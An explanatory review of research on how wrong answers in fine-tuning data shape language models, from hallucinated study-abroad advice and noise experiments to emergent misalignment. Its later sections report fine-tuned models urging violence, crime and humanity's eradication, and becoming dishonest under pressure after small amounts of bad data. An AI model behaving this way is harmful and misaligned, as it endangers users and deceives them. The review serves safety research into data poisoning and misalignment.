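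Hosen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 2,274 of these conversations, using LoRA, and compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 50 held-out questions. The fine-tuned model's answers were more similar to Gemini's. But a blind judge, itself a language model, preferred the original's answer on 23 questions and the fine-tuned model's on only nine. The judge gave the two models different marks for accuracy on 18 questions. Hosen checked the answers to the most sensitive of these against official sources and found four false claims from the fine-tuned model and none from the original.

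For each false claim, Hosen then looked up training answers on the same topic and checked them against the same sources.

| Topic | Fine-tuned model's claim | Related error in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Health cover in Australia | International students can join Medicare, the public scheme, after six months (in general they can't) | They may be eligible after 12 months |
| Medical degrees | Explains how to enter a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford, which has no such degree | Gives entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford, whose degree has a different name |
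| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Names specific scholarships with no sign that they exist | Lists Brazil under Commonwealth Scholarships, though it isn't a Commonwealth member |
| Harvard Medical School | All applicants must submit scores from the GRE, a general graduate admissions test | Invents requirements for the non-existent data science degree |

Hosen also estimated how common errors were in the data. In a random sample of 40 training answers, a language model found clear factual errors in 11 (27.5%), or in 16 (40%) if less certain cases count. The sample was small, so the 95% intervals are wide (16% to 43% and 26% to 55%), and no human checked the model's verdicts. Earlier versions of the paper, which presented the adviser as a contribution to educational guidance, did not include this audit.

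The matches are between kinds of error rather than exact sentences, and some are much closer than others. The Medicare match is convincing because both texts contain the same specific mistake, that people become eligible by living in Australia for long enough, although the periods differ. The two Harvard texts have little in common except that they are about the same school and each include a made-up requirement.

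Loose matches are also easy to find in data with this many errors. If 27.5% of answers contain an error, ten randomly chosen answers on a topic will include at least one faulty answer about 96% of the time. A search for any error on the topic would therefore nearly always succeed, whether or not the model had learned from that error.

Hosen concludes only that the data is sufficient to account for the errors. The original model answered the same four questions without these mistakes, so something in the fine-tuning produced them. But the model may have learned only to state specifics with confidence, and then made them up itself. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that training on facts that are new to a model also makes it more prone to inventing things. Hosen suggests that these explanations could be separated by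 comparing the model's error rate on questions whose nearest training examples are correct with its rate on questions whose nearest examples are wrong. Hosen did not run this test or train a comparison model on corrected data.

### What a match can prove

Ghosh and colleagues traced false claims on a much larger scale. Human experts marked phrases in models' answers that were false or unhelpful, and a text search found about 72% of these phrases in the fine-tuning data. Experts then read the training examples that contained them and, for models with full fine-tuning, judged that 87% of 1,000 marked phrases were causally connected to the data. Nobody tested this judgement by removing the examples and retraining the models.

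Their examples show why a match between a model's false answer and its training text doesn't prove that the text was wrong. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model borrowed from training answers about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Models did this regardless of the dataset's quality. A true sentence can therefore become a false claim when a model uses it to answer a different question.

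With LoRA, the experts saw a causal connection for only 13.9% of 500 phrases. Hosen also used LoRA, which makes copied content somewhat less likely there. However, the adviser's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was four times as high as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments.

Research on code comes closer to a controlled comparison, though it concerns models' original training rather than fine-tuning. Many bugs in public code have a known fix, so researchers can check whether a model writes the bug or the fix word for word. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's Codex produced known bugs up to twice as often as the known correct code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that 44.44% of the bugs written by seven models were identical to historical ones.

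These figures alone do not establish copying, because an exact match with a known error can be a coincidence. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) checked what was in the training data and found that models wrote the bug more often than the fix even when the data contained only the fix. Programmers' slips are apparently natural enough for a model to make them without having seen that instance. The preference for bugs was stronger when the data contained only the bug, and that difference is the evidence for copying.

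### More errors than the data contains

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuned models made errors at higher rates than their training data. A model that copied its data exactly would make them at the same rate. They studied three datasets of human conversations in which one speaker has a background text, such as a Wikipedia passage, and should base replies on it. They counted a reply as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in that text, even if it was true, so opinions and personal anecdotes counted. They fine-tuned models on each dataset and had two linguists label 200 replies from each model.

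| Dataset | Human replies | GPT2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG (films) | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

GPT2, a small early OpenAI model, exceeded the human rate by 15 to 19 points, which is too much to be chance with samples of this size, but some of the smaller gaps could be noise. The human baseline is also uncertain. When crowdworkers labelled 4,000 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, they put the rate at 74.4%. Using that figure would cut GPT2's excess on that dataset to about 7 points and remove DoHA's. Models also don't always amplify the errors. CTRL, which uses special tokens to steer replies towards the background text, fell well below the human rate on one dataset, although 42% of its replies there were unhelpful, mostly because they copied the text and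 ignored the conversation.

The decoding method can make a model's error rate higher than the share of errors in its data. Suppose a model has matched its data perfectly and gives a 62% probability to starting an unsupported reply and 38% to starting a supported one. Random sampling reproduces the 62%. A temperature of 0.5 raises it to about 73%, and greedy decoding makes every reply unsupported. Dziri and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, here 0.6. With only these two options, the unsupported one would pass the threshold alone and be chosen every time. Real replies involve many choices among many tokens, so the effect is weaker. Giving more weight to likely tokens reduces errors when the right answer is the most common one, but increases them when the error is more common.

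Dziri and colleagues instead suspect that models often give the correct reply the highest probability, but that sampling then picks a different one. They also suggest that an unsupported phrase early in a reply can lead to more, because a model continues human-written text in training but its own text in use. They tested none of these explanations, and a model as weak as GPT2 may have failed to use the background text, which would add errors that the data did not cause.

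The figures compare rates, so they can't show whether the model copied any particular statement. In one example, GPT2 answered a question about cinematography by claiming that it had been doing photography for over 15 years. The people in the training conversations often talk about their own lives, and the model had learned to do the same, so it could have made this claim even if it appears nowhere in the data.

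## The view that the form of an error decides whether it is learned

GPT2's claim about photography fitted a pattern in its training data. Some researchers expect such patterns to matter more than the number of errors. They think a model learns errors that it can predict from the prompt but mostly doesn't learn others.

The form of an error should matter because it affects how far a model can lower its loss by learning the error. Suppose 20% of the stored answers to a set of yes/no questions are wrong. If the errors are random, a model that can't tell which answers are wrong does best by giving the right answer a probability of 80%, for an average loss of about 0.50. If the wrong answers instead belong to exactly those questions that mention a date, the model can reduce its loss to zero by reversing its answer whenever it sees a date, so training pushes it to learn the error along with the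 correct answers to the other questions.

A model can also reach zero loss on random errors by memorising each one, as Du and colleagues' small models eventually did. The view is therefore about what a model learns before it starts memorising and how it answers new questions.

### Errors in the input and errors in the output

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen compared errors in different parts of a training example. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They damaged 20%, 30% or 40% of the training data in one of three ways.

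"Flips" replaced the stored output. A review's label changed from positive to negative or the reverse, a question received an answer drawn at random from the rest of the data, and a sentence received an unrelated French translation. Typing errors changed single characters in about 10% of the input's words. Grammar errors affected about 15% of the words, such as by turning "is" into "are". These results are for the two larger models, measured by accuracy for reviews and by overlap with the reference text for the other tasks.

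| Task and model | Clean data | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | 40% typing errors | 40% grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
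| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

At a 40% error rate, flipping the answers lowered Qwen2's score on reviews by almost 37 points, while typing errors lowered it by 0.2. A misspelt review is still positive or negative, so its meaning still matches the stored answer, and flipping the answer breaks that match. As with T0, the loss covered only the response, not the misspelt text.

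Some of the figures are too erratic to trust. Llama-2's score on questions falls from 79.0 to 52.2 as the share of flipped labels rises from 20% to 30%, then climbs back to 73.9 at 40%. On reviews, it did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none. More errors should not help, so chance differences between training runs are probably large, at least for this model. Li and Sen repeated the training with other random seeds for only one of these settings. The earlier version of their paper describes wrong labels as consistently the most harmful kind of noise, but the later version, which covers five models and four tasks and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, describes them as only generally the most harmful.

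With 40% of the review labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 75.5% after full fine-tuning and 73.9% after LoRA. This side result is a single comparison on a small model, but it provides no evidence that LoRA protects against wrong labels.

The main comparison is flawed because its errors differ in severity as well as position. A flip replaces the whole output, whereas typing errors leave about nine words in ten intact. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras damaged the inputs much more heavily in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They combined about 123,000 examples from three instruction datasets and left the outputs alone. They then altered between none and all of the instructions, for example by shuffling, deleting or misspelling a quarter of an instruction's words. Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.1% on MMLU's exam questions after training on intact instructions and 78.6% after training with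 every instruction damaged.

Scores like these are limited evidence because fine-tuning changed them little in the first place. Even with clean instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 moved by less than a point on each of the study's three main benchmarks, so there was little change for damaged instructions to undo. The study's results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, avoid this problem. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave truthful and informative answers to 33.5% of the questions. Training on clean GPT4-Alpaca data, a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, raised this to 60.2%. Training on the same data with the words of every instruction completely shuffled raised it to 61.3%. The model clearly learned from the data, and it learned just as well when the instructions were scrambled.

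Alajrami and colleagues suggest that models can often infer the task from the rest of the input. A scrambled instruction also keeps all its words, so it still names the topic and usually the operation. So in both studies, the output in the training data was still a good answer to the input the model received.

Some input errors, however, turn the stored output into a bad answer, as in the example of the tweet about the 63 bears. An error's position therefore seems to matter mainly because errors in the output are more likely to break the link between prompt and answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues told the experts who labelled errors to judge most examples by their outputs alone, because nobody knew whether a poor input with a good output helps or harms instruction tuning.

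### Measuring whether a model prefers the truth

Li and Sen's errors also differ in how predictable they are. A flipped review label can only be the opposite label, while a random answer to a question could be almost anything. Krestnikov deliberately varied how predictable the errors were, using models he trained from scratch.

A program wrote 5,000 problems for the dataset in which each problem appears twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. The problems were of four types, including equations to solve and expressions to factor. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

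To find out which solution a model preferred, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his program could have written for a problem, 12 on average for the random slips. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

A model that only matches the frequencies in its data scores 50%, however many other mistakes were possible, so a higher score indicates a preference for the correct solution.

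The usual test overstates the preference for the correct solution because it compares that solution with only one wrong solution. A model that gives 50% probability to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten wrong ones has no overall preference for the truth, but it prefers the correct solution in every comparison. The table gives both measures, in per cent, averaged over four training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairs won | Random errors: share | Consistent errors: share | Consistent errors: share, solutions of equal length |
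|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

The largest model's advantage over chance is 37 points when measured by the paired test and nine points when measured by the share. Nine points is still a real preference for the correct solution over random errors. No model had any preference for the truth when the errors followed a consistent false rule.

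The shares below 50% have two causes other than a preference for errors. First, small models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in their data. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems with no wrong solutions, the correct solution's share was 64.1% for the smallest model and 99.7% for the largest. Second, the shares for consistent errors are slightly below 50% because those wrong solutions were a little shorter than the correct ones. A shorter text tends to receive more probability because it has fewer tokens to predict. The last column removes this difference in length, and the shares move closer to 50%.

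The first version of Krestnikov's paper made stronger claims, three of which he has withdrawn. The first was that consistent errors fell below chance, which turned out to be an effect of length. The second was that models of every size preferred the truth, which the share does not support. The third was that this preference grew with the complexity of the false rule, so that a model would resist an elaborate falsehood more than a simple one.

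To test that last claim, he had the false rule add an offset to a product, with the offset taken from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A longer table gives the model more to learn. The largest model's preference for the truth rose from 55.6% with one entry to 71.8% with 64 when measured against the one wrong solution in the data, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the wrong solutions the table could produce. The model hadn't learned the long tables, so it spread its probability over many wrong solutions, which looked like a preference for the truth on the first measure.

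The same test produced an exception that Krestnikov can't explain. A table with one entry adds the same number every time, so it is a perfectly consistent false rule, yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at every model size. It may matter that the rule corrupts only the first multiplication, but he did not test this. In most of his experiments, consistency makes a model more likely to learn an error, but it doesn't decide the outcome in all of them.

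### Errors that the model can predict

Krestnikov came closer to isolating predictability in a further experiment, which kept the same list of about 17 possible wrong solutions per problem and changed only how one was chosen. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. In harder versions, the model had to add up the last digits of two or three numbers. In the hardest, the choice depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem. These are the shares on new problems for models with 474 million parameters.

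| What determines the wrong solution | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| The sum of all the numbers | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The row for the sum of all the numbers is the most informative. Those errors follow an exact rule, but no model learned it, and the share was almost the same as with random errors. So the errors apparently have to follow a rule that the model is able to find. In principle, a more capable model could then learn an error that a weaker one can't distinguish from noise, although Krestnikov's largest model, with about 3 billion parameters, didn't learn this rule.

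Despite the low share for the single digit, the models still favoured the correct solution over the wrong one that the digit selects, giving it 65.1% of the probability when only those two are compared. The share may have fallen because the models put more probability on wrong solutions in general. The datasets also contained different problems, and the rule based on the sum could select from all the wrong solutions, whereas the rules based on last digits could select from only about ten. Krestnikov lists most of these limits.

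Models also did not favour the truth over consistent falsehoods in ordinary text. In one experiment with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, names in half of the training text were replaced according to one fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". When the true and false versions of a paragraph were compared, models preferred the true one in 46% to 49% of cases. This comparison is fair because each paragraph has only one false version.

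None of this evidence comes from fine-tuning. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on data in which correct and false solutions appeared equally often. Fine-tuning usually starts with a model that already has some tendency towards the right answer, which a false rule has to overcome. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that such noise has little effect on how well GPT-2 models predict the next token, but this finding is also about pre-training.

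Evidence from fine-tuned models also supports this view, though less clearly. Khan and Misri's classifier lost about twice as much accuracy when its wrong labels all fell on one confusable option. Li and Sen cite Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT, an early Google language model, handled artificial label errors well but did much worse with realistic ones that depended on the content of the text. In translation, Li and Sen's own random replacements lowered Qwen2's score by only about two points out of 45. A doctoral thesis by Zhu reports that fine-tuning on 32 high-quality translations gave better results than fine-tuning on 1,024 mediocre ones. An unrelated French sentence gives a model almost nothing to imitate, while a mediocre translation may contain patterns it can learn. The two translation results come from different experiments, though, and a mediocre translation isn't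 necessarily a wrong one.

The results for question answering fit the view badly. Li and Sen drew the wrong answers at random, so the model could not have predicted them, but Qwen2 still lost 18 points at 40%. Unpredictable errors can do harm because random answers lower the model's confidence in the right one and use up examples it could have learned from.

### Errors that carry through a calculation

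In a solution with several steps, an error can be confined to one step or affect all the later ones. To add 47 and 38, a correct solution adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and gets 85. An isolated slip might change the 15 to 12 but leave the later lines unchanged, so the solution still ends in 85. If the slip happens during the calculation and loses the carry, the next step adds only 4 and 3, and the answer is 75.

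Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared isolated errors with errors that carry forward. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 410 million parameters, on sets of 20,000 worked solutions. The tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and finding the median of a list. To create isolated errors, a program wrote a correct solution and then changed digits in it at random. To create errors that carry forward, the program altered numbers during the calculation and continued from the altered values. The numbers in the question were always correct.

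The model learned addition perfectly even when every solution in the dataset contained isolated errors and 70% of all the digits had been changed. When 90% had been changed, it learned nothing. The averaging argument predicts something similar, since with ten possible digits the right one stays the most common until about 90% are wrong.

Havrilla and Iyer favour another explanation. A written solution repeats much of its information, so the model can draw on several earlier steps and doesn't depend on any one being right. In support of this, models trained on answers without any working were much more fragile. Their accuracy on addition fell steadily to zero as the share of solutions with errors rose to 100%, almost regardless of how many digits were wrong. But in the comparison on clean data, the models without working trained for 100 epochs and the others for 10. If the same was true of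 the noisy runs, the models without working had far more opportunity to memorise wrong answers.

Fewer isolated errors were enough to harm the model's performance on harder tasks. When finding the median, the model mostly failed on lists of even length, where it has to average the two middle numbers. The solutions did not spell out the division by two, so the model had to learn it from the results, many of which were corrupt. Multiplication and division had the same weakness because their solutions treated each addition as a single step, and redundant working can protect a model only if it is written out.

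Errors that carried forward did much more damage. When the program altered numbers with a probability above 50%, performance collapsed on every task. When the task was to find the median, the model could not reliably learn to divide by two once the probability exceeded 30%.

These percentages overstate the gap because the two scales measure different things. Changing a digit after the solution is written makes only that digit wrong, whereas changing a number during the calculation makes most of what follows wrong. So 50% on the second scale means far more wrong text than 50% on the first. Solutions with errors introduced during the calculation could also become much longer, which alone would make them harder to learn from. Havrilla and Iyer did not compare datasets with equal numbers of wrong digits.

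The result also counts against the idea that only predictability matters. Each alteration is random, and every later step follows correctly from the altered number, so a model that learned only the predictable part would learn to calculate correctly. The trained model does not, and Havrilla and Iyer suggest that this is because it no longer has correct earlier steps to check against. If so, a model can resist an unpredictable error only when enough correct text surrounds the error.

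This distinction would help explain why Chandra and colleagues' models improved after training on reasoning that ended in wrong answers. Havrilla and Iyer expect solutions written by large models to contain many local slips and fewer errors that derail the whole calculation. They did not measure this, and all their fine-tuning experiments used one small model on arithmetic and list tasks that a program can solve.

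They also put flawed solutions into GPT-4's prompt as examples, with no fine-tuning. With six such examples, accuracy on addition fell in proportion to the share that contained isolated errors. The models differ too much for a strict comparison, but tolerance of isolated errors may depend on having thousands of examples, across which the correct digit can still be the most common one.

### Errors that affect a whole task

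In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors. Whether the results carry over to real datasets depends on what natural errors look like, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues provide some evidence of this from their attempts to detect natural errors.

Their best method for single examples recorded the probability that a model gave to each stored output during training, and treated outputs with a low average probability as likely errors. They measured success by average precision, which is 100% if the method ranks every faulty example above every sound one, and roughly the proportion of faulty examples if the ranking is random.

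| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Random ranking | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Planted | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Natural | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca | Natural | 45.1% | 55.4% |

The planted errors were much easier to find than the natural ones. Among the planted errors, those in the output were easier to find than truncated inputs (89.4% against 68.0%), which fits the finding that wrong outputs disturb training more.

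Weber-Genzel and colleagues then scored whole tasks by taking the mean or median score of each task's examples. On Super-NaturalInstructions, average precision rose from 48.1% for single examples to 69.3% for tasks. They don't report what a random ranking of tasks would score, so part of the increase may come from a higher chance level. If the test compared each of the 17 faulty tasks with its corrected version, chance would be about 50%. The method would then beat chance by about 19 points for tasks and 13 for examples, a smaller difference than the raw scores suggest.

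Ranking tasks can work well only if errors cluster in particular tasks, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that natural errors in such collections often affect a large proportion of a task's examples. Errors are likely to cluster because a contributor converts an existing dataset with one template or script, and a mistake in it recurs in every example it produces. Reversed yes/no labels and empty outputs like those T0 learned can both arise this way.

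Errors of this kind are easy to predict, which could make them hard to detect. On the planted errors, the best detection result fell from 84.3% with a model of 60 million parameters to 66.0% with one of 3 billion, perhaps because the larger model learned the faulty outputs sooner and no longer assigned them low probability. Newer detection methods may share the problem. In *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models*, Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues rank examples from easy to hard to learn to help find the noisy ones. This ranking could place an error that follows a simple rule among the easy examples.

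If the errors in real data often come from one faulty script, experiments that scatter errors at random test the kind that models are least likely to learn. These experiments would then underestimate how often a model trained on real data repeats the errors in it.

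## The view that wrong answers can change a model's conduct in general

A faulty script can spoil a whole task, but the damage described so far mostly stays on that task or appears as lower scores. Emergent misalignment also affects a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered and named it in *Emergent Misalignment*.

### Insecure code and the teaching control

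Their dataset pairs 6,000 ordinary programming requests with code that contains security holes, such as code that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) point out in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the flaws are not acknowledged in any example, so the data contains no statement of harmful intent.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on this data and asked it questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some answers the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for humanity to be eradicated.

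Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that, by this measure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

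Betley and colleagues then kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests, so that the user openly asked for insecure code for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code is nearly the same in both datasets, so the flaw alone can't explain the difference. The request changes what the code suggests about its author. Someone who hands over unsafe code without warning is careless or malicious, while someone who supplies it for a lesson is being helpful.

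The control has not worked on every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both datasets, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. The first weight update pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers with the insecure code than with the teaching version, but this difference did not appear in its judged answers.

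### Inferring an author

Bayes' rule shows why the request would matter if fine-tuning works like an inference about the author. Suppose that one person wrote the whole dataset, and that this person is either malicious (M) or helpful (H). Each example multiplies the odds of M against H by

p(answer | request, M) / p(answer | request, H)

If M leaves a silent security hole half the time and H does so by mistake 5% of the time, one flawed answer multiplies the odds of M over H by 10, and three raise them from 1 to 1,000 to even. If the request asks for insecure code for a lesson, both authors supply it with nearly equal probability, so the answer hardly changes the odds.

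The same reasoning implies a threshold for mixed data. A secure answer multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, so the flawed answers outweigh the secure ones only if they make up more than about 22% of the dataset. If H made mistakes 20% of the time, the threshold would rise to about 34%, because each flawed answer would be weaker evidence about its author.

These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. Nadaf contrasts this account with a simpler one, in which the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

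### Bad advice in eight domains

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether the effect depends on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

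They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set and tested it on 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues' work. They used a stricter definition of misalignment, which required malice or the promotion of something illegal or unethical. Every wrong-answer dataset caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

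Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because the graders classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more such answers. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the standard one, so the effect isn't simply a loss of that training.

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only at 75%. This difference fits the inference account if silent security holes are a more common honest mistake than harmful health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest other reasons for the weaker effect of code. They generated the code data differently, and models trained on it tend to answer in code, which the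 grader doesn't count as misaligned. They don't treat 25% as a safe limit, and *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* reports harmful output from GPT-4o when as little as 10% of the data was incorrect.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, each active on relatively few inputs. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test prompts had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened or weakened each one and observed how the answers changed.

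Ten features had a strong effect. Wang and colleagues call the most powerful one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the loss. But the character has other habits, so the model's behaviour also changes on questions unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

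The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the dataset was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. So bad data may begin to change the model at a share well below the one at which harmful answers appear. This doesn't show that a model trained on a dataset with 5% bad data behaves badly in some way the test missed.

Wang and colleagues easily reversed the effect by training the insecure-code model further on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5% in the same number of updates. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 updates, and the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Correct data from another field apparently suppressed the general misalignment better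 than it suppressed the original habit of writing insecure code. Domingues and colleagues also warn that some fixes only hide the misalignment until a particular cue brings it back.

### Dishonesty after 1% bad data

The lowest threshold comes from a study of dishonesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful medical advice into 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They then tested the models on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when a company instructs it to call an unsafe product healthy. They report that 1% bad data, about 100 examples, reduced honesty by more than 20%.

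That figure comes from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the "provided facts" part of MASK, where higher scores mean more honest answers. The model's score was 25% lower than before fine-tuning. The full scores for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters are less clear.

| Training data | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Clean data only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
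| 1% bad advice | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

The study's text reports an 8% decline for Llama at 1%, but its table shows a score on provided facts slightly above the untuned model's. The model trained on clean data is a better comparison, and relative to that model the score fell from 62.8 to 50.4. The disinformation score fell by a similar amount, and the statistics score didn't change. Training on clean data had already cut the statistics score by more than half, and misalignment is not a plausible explanation for that drop.

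On a second test, DeceptionBench, Llama showed no clear rise in deception below 30% bad data. Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% bad data, but the test has only about 180 items, so the rise is about seven answers. When Hu and colleagues replaced Alpaca with Dolly, Qwen's rate was slightly lower with 2% bad data than with clean data.

The MASK scores also don't appear to measure a single trait. After training on nothing but bad medical advice, Qwen's disinformation score rose from 44 to about 98, close to perfect honesty, while its score on provided facts fell from 59 to 32. The study is good evidence that a small amount of bad advice can change some answers under pressure, but much weaker evidence that 1% makes a model dishonest in general.

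### Villains on the web

If fine-tuning strengthens characters that a model learned from its original training text, training on that text again might have the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama and Gemma models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified features that could make each model misaligned, then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated those features. Many of the documents they found were about villains, domination or manipulation.

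They built two kinds of training set from these documents. In one, a model wrote a suitable request for each document, and another model tidied the human-written text while preserving its content and tone. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new request and response, using each document only as inspiration.

The human-written text didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, from a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The synthetic pairs produced misalignment rates of up to about 10% with incoherence below 10%, even when the documents had been chosen using a different model's features. In the same study, subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

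The topic still mattered, since with the larger Gemma model, synthetic pairs based on villain documents gave 10.4% misaligned answers, against 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the effect comes from the request-and-response format or from the phrasing of model-written text. The documents themselves were also paired with requests, but a blog post about a villain is an odd reply, whereas a model-written reply looks like something an assistant would say. The researchers suggest that the synthetic data may attach an existing character to the assistant role.

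None of this tests wrong answers directly, since a story about a villain isn't an error. But it suggests that harmful content in a fine-tuning dataset is more likely to affect a model's general conduct when it appears as the assistant's own reply.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

The training method can matter as much as the data. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the insecure-code dataset with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The model trained with LoRA gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model did so 0.3% of the time. The rate for full fine-tuning stayed close to zero in four repeated runs and across several learning rates and training lengths.

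With LoRA, the rate fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing malicious persona that happens to produce similar code, whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately. Consistent with this, measurements showed that LoRA moved the models' internal activity towards the persona, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly away.

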